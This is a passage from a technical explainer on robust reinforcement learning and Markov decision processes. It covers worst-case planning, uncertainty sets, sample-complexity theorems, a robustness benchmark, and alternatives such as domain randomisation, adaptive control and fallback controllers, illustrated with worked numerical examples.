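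H is the expected total harm, such as the number of collisions, usually with later harm discounted. Suppose the limit for B is one failure per 1,000 uses. After only 100 clean trials, B is ruled out because, by the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. It would be ruled out even if each success earned a reward of a million. The designer could allow B after about 3,000 clean trials.

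Harm needs a separate limit because the model with the lowest reward may not be the one with the most harm. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 40 on a slippery floor, where it moves slowly and causes 0.01 collisions on average. On a floor with good grip, it earns 90 but causes 0.2 collisions. With a penalty of 100 per collision, its net reward is 39 on the slippery floor and 70 on the floor with good grip. A robust planner that uses only net reward therefore treats the slippery floor as the worst case, even though the robot causes fewer collisions there. A separate limit of 0.05 collisions on each floor would rule out the policy because it causes 0.2 on the floor with good grip.

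Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, turn the limits into penalties with adjustable weights. The opponent picks both the model and the weights. If the policy exceeds a limit under any plausible model, the opponent can raise that limit's weight without bound, so only policies that stay within the limits under every plausible model have a finite score. Their algorithm alternates between improving the policy and making the model less favourable to it.

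There may be no policy that meets the limits under every plausible model. The convergence analysis by Bossens and Nitanda assumes that, for each plausible model, some policy meets the limits with some margin, but that policy may differ from model to model. If a vehicle has to steer left under one model and right under another, and can't tell which one applies, no single policy is safe under both. The designer then has to collect data that exclude one of the models, add a sensor that distinguishes them, accept a higher limit, or not use the controller.

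## What robustness costs and how well it works

A robust planner optimizes for the worst model in its uncertainty set. If the true model is better than that, the planner may earn less reward than a less cautious policy would. Researchers call this tendency *conservatism*, and the amount of reward lost depends mainly on the size and shape of the set.

### The price of caution

After 100 clean trials of action B, the robust planner chooses A, which always earns 10. A earns 2 less per decision than B if B never fails, but 8.12 more on average if B fails 1 per cent of the time. If these are the only two possibilities, B is the better bet once the chance that it never fails exceeds 80 per cent. A run of 100 clean trials is 2.7 times as likely if B never fails as if it fails 1 per cent of the time, so an owner who put the chance that B never fails at 60 per cent before the trials should put it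 at about 80 per cent after them. An owner with good reason to put it higher than 80 per cent after the trials loses money on average by following the worst-case rule.

Robustness sometimes brings little benefit. The Portuguese battery planner used crude forecasts but still missed less than 1 per cent of the achievable saving. Guarding against forecast errors could have recovered at most that shortfall, and an overcautious policy could easily have lost more.

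The loss from rejecting a safe B lasts until enough clean trials have been run to accept it. At one trial every fifteen minutes, a tight binomial limit requires 1,515 clean trials, or 16 days, while a generic L1 set requires 470,000, or 13 years. The L1 set requires more because its limit on the failure rate shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n after n clean trials, while the binomial limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

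The L1 set is also larger than necessary when an action has many possible next states, because it guards against errors in the probability of every group of them. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) shrinks the set by assuming that the planner knows how the states rank in value. The set then only has to cover errors in the probability of reaching the best state, one of the best two, and so on. With 100 next states, this reduces the number of groups to check from 2^100 to 99, and the number of samples needed for the same accuracy in the average value from about 57,800 to 6,100. A planner rarely knows the ranking in advance, and the paper uses the smaller set mainly to show how loose the general bound is.

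*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) tests a robust planning method on a simulated hopping robot whose controller had already learned an ordinary policy and a model. At each step, the controller simulated candidate plans and moved every predicted state, within a radius set by hand, in the direction that lowered its estimated value. The robot then coped better with changes to its mass and friction. Radii from 0.045 to 0.075 worked about equally well, but performance dropped at 0.12. The method needs no retraining, so an operator could adjust the radius after deployment. It has no formal guarantee, because it relies on values learned for the ordinary model.

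### When rectangular sets are too pessimistic

Suppose a drone has to fly 10 kilometres out and 10 back at an airspeed of 40 kilometres an hour, in a steady wind of up to 10 kilometres an hour along the route. With no wind, the trip takes 30 minutes. In the strongest wind, it takes 20 minutes one way and 12 the other, for a total of 32. A rectangular uncertainty set lets the wind vary independently on each leg, so it includes a headwind both ways, which would make the trip take 40 minutes. If the battery lasts 35 minutes, a planner using that set cancels a flight that is safe in every plausible wind.

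If wind speed is the only unknown, the designer can check each value. Larger problems are much harder because non-rectangular sets generally lack a convergent Bellman update (*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2025).

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, found a class of linked sets that is still easy to solve. They write every transition distribution as a weighted average of a few shared distributions, called factors:

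$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_i(s,a)\, w_i(s')$$

The weights u are fixed, and each factor w can vary within its own set. In a medical model, the factors might represent genetics or demographics, which influence a patient's progress in every state of health. Each sweep of the algorithm finds the worst plausible version of each factor, then scores every action by the weighted average of the factors' values and keeps the best action. The resulting policy needs no random choices.

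They tried this on a machine that wears out, where the owner decides when to repair it, and on a small model of drug dosing. The comparison was with an s-rectangular set, which links only the actions within a state. Scores are scaled so that the ordinary policy earns 100 under the estimated model, and no single probability could be wrong by more than 9 percentage points:

| Policy and set | Machine: estimated model | Machine: worst case | Dosing: estimated model | Dosing: worst case |
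|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, factor set | 100 | 90.0 | 100 | 35.6 |
| Robust, factor set | 100 | 90.0 | 92.9 | 36.6 |
| Ordinary, rectangular set | 100 | 85.5 | 100 | 31.5 |
| Robust, rectangular set | 97.8 | 86.6 | 89.6 | 38.7 |

For the machine, the rectangular planner loses 2.2 points under the estimated model and gains 1.1 in the worst case. With the factor set, the ordinary policy is already the most robust one, so robustness requires no loss under the estimated model. For dosing, the factor planner loses 7.1 points under the estimated model and gains 0.9 in the worst case, which is a poor trade-off for anyone who cares about more than the worst case.

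Goyal and Grand-Clement conclude that factor sets are less conservative, but the two sets they compare also differ in size. In the machine example, the rectangular set lets the opponent make an error about 41 per cent larger in the one action that a fixed policy uses. The ordinary policy's worst-case loss is 46 per cent larger under that set, so the extra size could explain most of the difference. A factor set wouldn't help the drone, because the opponent still picks the worst version of each factor against the same values in every state, so the links between states don't limit its choices.

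The stronger argument for factors is statistical. The machine model has 20 state-action pairs but only 12 factors, so records from several pairs could help estimate each factor. A smaller set would then give the same confidence, but only if the weights are right.

Mannor, Mebel and Xu developed other sets that restrain the opponent directly by capping the number of states in which the model can deviate from its estimate. In the earlier plan with ten components, a rectangular set gave a worst-case failure chance of 16 per cent. If at most two components could fail more often than estimated from their clean records, the figure would be under 4 per cent. The designer would need an engineering reason for the cap, such as the components coming from separate suppliers.

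### Does a robust policy need more data?

The confidence sets in the previous section shrink as data accumulate, but most research on how many samples robustness requires uses a set with a fixed radius. The designer chooses this radius in advance to allow for differences between the system that supplied the data and the one the policy will run on. The planner still has to estimate the centre of the set from samples.

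For an ordinary policy, the number of samples needed grows as SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and ε is the tolerated loss. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that with a total variation set of radius σ (an L1 set of radius 2σ), the number grows as

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\max\{1-\gamma,\;\sigma\}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

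Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, this requirement is never larger than the ordinary one, and at γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1 it is a tenth as large.

Robust learning needs less data here because the opponent can send the system to its worst state with probability σ at every step, which narrows the gap in value between the best and worst starting states. At these settings the gap is at most about 10, compared with 100 in an ordinary problem, so an error in the probabilities does less harm. But ε measures the shortfall in worst-case value, so the theorem doesn't imply that the policy comes within ε of the best one for the system that supplied the data.

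With chi-squared sets, robust planning can instead need more samples than ordinary planning, because the opponent can multiply the chance of a rare event. With a limit of 1, it can raise a probability of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. The planner therefore has to estimate the rare event's probability accurately. If the sample misses the event, the estimated probability is zero and the opponent cannot raise it. Shi and colleagues proved that, at this limit, the sample requirement is larger than the ordinary one by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99.

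The results are similar for sets defined by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, with the candidate distribution as the first argument. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, proved that learning with a very small set requires no more samples than ordinary learning. With a divergence limit of 0.5 and γ = 0.99, their lower bound is about 80 times the ordinary requirement, again ignoring constants. Their upper bound also depends on the probability of the rarest transition. It is about 140 times the ordinary requirement if that probability is 1 per cent, and about 7,000 times if it is 1 in 10,000.

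If the KL limit is very large, the opponent can make any possible next state certain, so the policy treats an accident with a 1 per cent chance as though it were sure to happen. The problem also becomes simpler, because the planner only needs to know which next states are possible. That takes enough samples to see each one, roughly 100 per state-action pair if the rarest has a probability of 1 per cent.

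These theorems assume a sampler that can try any action in any state. Shi and colleagues also cover logged data in which every state-action pair appears. The amount of data the planner needs then depends on how often the rarest pair appears. If that pair makes up 1 in 100,000 records instead of 1 in 1,000, the planner needs a hundred times as much data.

*ORVIT* (2025) studies a controller that must learn while it runs. For KL sets, its upper bound contains the factor e^(2H²), where H is the number of steps in a run. This factor is about 10^87 for a ten-step run. The matching lower bound doesn't contain it, so the factor may come from the proof rather than the problem itself.

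### The RobustRLlib benchmark

The theorems don't show how well robust methods work with neural networks. The broadest recent test is RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026. Its main comparison covers 14 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones on simulated walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. Each algorithm learned the unmodified task, although some robust methods varied it during training. The researchers then froze the policies and tested them under 220 changes to gravity, body shape, motor strength, friction and other conditions. They trained each policy from five random starting points and ran 20 test episodes per condition. A score of 0 roughly matches random behaviour, and 100 matches a strong reference.

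Robust methods led at every level of difficulty, but their lead was smallest under the most severe changes, where users would need it most. The lead was 10.3 points under the mildest changes, such as gravity 10 per cent too high or too low, and 5.1 points under the most severe, such as gravity 40 per cent too high or too low. Both the robust methods and the others performed worse as the changes grew.

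Part of the lead comes from the algorithms on which the robust methods were built. For ten of the 14, Chen and colleagues could compare the robust version with its own standard version:

| Type of robust method | Gain over its own standard version | Gain over the average standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| Online, varied training environment | 6.6 | 9.6 |
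| Offline, changed learning rule | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Offline, altered data | −0.1 | 7.6 |
| Offline, generated futures | 2.5 | 9.8 |

The first column better measures what robustness adds, and its 95 per cent intervals for the last two types include zero. RFQI, the algorithm closest to robust value iteration, has no matching standard version, so the benchmark can't isolate the contribution of its worst-case calculation. The scores are also averages over the test conditions, whereas a robust MDP is meant to raise the lowest score.

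A second set of tests, on the hopping robot, compared methods by the type of disturbance. A method's strengths didn't reliably match the error it was designed for. Domain randomisation, which is meant for changes in physics, performed best on those changes and also on delays. A method trained against false observations performed best when observations were disturbed and also when actions were. Among offline methods, the best performer depended on the disturbance.

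Chen and colleagues then applied several disturbances at once to their strongest online and offline methods. Both methods' scores fell by more than half. Changes in physics lowered the scores most, but both methods had been designed for errors in observations, so the result is weak evidence against methods built for model error. Some conditions were also extreme. In an arm-pushing task, the arm's links weighed anywhere from 3 per cent of normal to 32 times normal.

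In simulation, a robot arm had to open a drawer under conditions outside the training range. It succeeded in 99.6 per cent of episodes both with domain randomisation and with SPiDR, which adds a safety penalty where simulators disagree. SPiDR kept the arm's joints within the safety limit in 84 per cent of episodes, and domain randomisation in none. Comparing only success rates would have missed this difference. The difference mainly shows the value of specifying a safety limit, because training with plain domain randomisation did not include one.

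### Collecting more data

If a failure is tolerable, the best response to an uncertain model may be to try the action and watch. Suppose again that B either never fails or fails 1 per cent of the time, and that the owner has 10,000 decisions to make. The owner can use B until it fails once, then switch permanently to A. Compared with always choosing A, this loses about 812 on average if B is dangerous and gains 20,000 if B is safe. The experiment is therefore worthwhile on average if the chance that B is safe is above 4 per cent, but a worst-case planner with no trials of B would never try it.

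If the loss from a failure is a million instead of 1,000, that chance has to be above 98 per cent. Collecting more data is therefore better than planning for the worst case when tests are cheap and the first failure is tolerable, as in the 2026 robot trials by Kordos and colleagues.

### Averaging over models

A planner can also choose the policy with the best average across plausible models. This suits an owner of many machines that differ independently of one another, because the fleet's reward per machine will be close to that average. Goyal and Grand-Clement tested their policies on 10,000 randomly altered models. For the machine, the ordinary policy averaged 97.6 and the rectangular robust policy 95.8. The worst case that the robust policy guarded against was rare in the sample.

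Domain randomisation is the usual way to train for average performance in robotics, and its results in the RobustRLlib benchmark are the best recent evidence for this approach. In the walking tasks, training varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by only 10 per cent, yet domain randomisation was among the strongest online methods under changes of up to 40 per cent. The benchmark's scoring favours it somewhat, since the scores also measure average performance.

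Averaging over the models is better than worst-case planning when the designer can justify the probabilities assigned to them and can tolerate an occasional bad outcome. It is worse when one error would affect the whole fleet, or when the decision depends on a failure probability that nobody has been able to measure.

### Adapting during operation

A fixed robust policy keeps giving up performance to guard against the worst case, even after the evidence shows that the worst case is false. Suppose a battery loses either 5 or 15 per cent of the energy each time it charges or discharges, and its owner can buy power at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour and use it to replace power at 12. Each kilowatt-hour bought earns 1.8 cents if the loss is 5 per cent, but loses 0.3 cents if it is 15 per cent. A worst-case planner therefore never trades. An adaptive controller makes one trade, measures the energy that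 comes back, and continues only if the loss is 5 per cent.

Adaptation is the better choice when the error shows up quickly and early mistakes do little harm, as with Weddington and colleagues' delay-tolerant walking robot of 2026. Planning ahead is better for the drone. It can measure the wind on the way out, but if it detects a strong tailwind only at the far end, it may not have enough charge left to return.

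The two approaches also combine well. A controller can start with a wide uncertainty set and narrow it as measurements arrive, so it is most cautious when it has the least data. Such a controller needs a rule for widening the set again if the system changes.

### Falling back on a trusted controller

In the last approach, a learned controller acts only while its actions pass a monitor's checks, and otherwise a simpler controller takes over. Engineers can then concentrate their checks on the monitor and the backup. Chen, Kuo and Ou's 2026 grid-battery controller had such a backup, and the 2025 diuretic policy of Lee, Tang and colleagues fell back on the doctors' judgement. Where a good conventional controller exists and the system can switch to it at any moment, this approach can take fewer resources than robust planning and be easier to explain.

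A backup has to suit the emergency. In the 2025 Spanish blackout, for example, the automatic defence system did not protect against excessive voltage.

The monitor also has to act early enough, and the designer needs a model to work out how early that is. In the earlier example, the tipping robot's tilt grows by 10 per cent per step without correction. If the backup can recover from 10 degrees and needs three steps to take over, the monitor must switch by 7.5 degrees. If the tilt really grows by 20 per cent per step, it will reach 13 degrees by the time the backup takes over, and the robot will fall. A designer who considers 20 per cent plausible should set the monitor to switch at 5.8 degrees. This is still worst-case planning, but it applies to one measurable number instead of the whole model, and it makes the backup take over more often.
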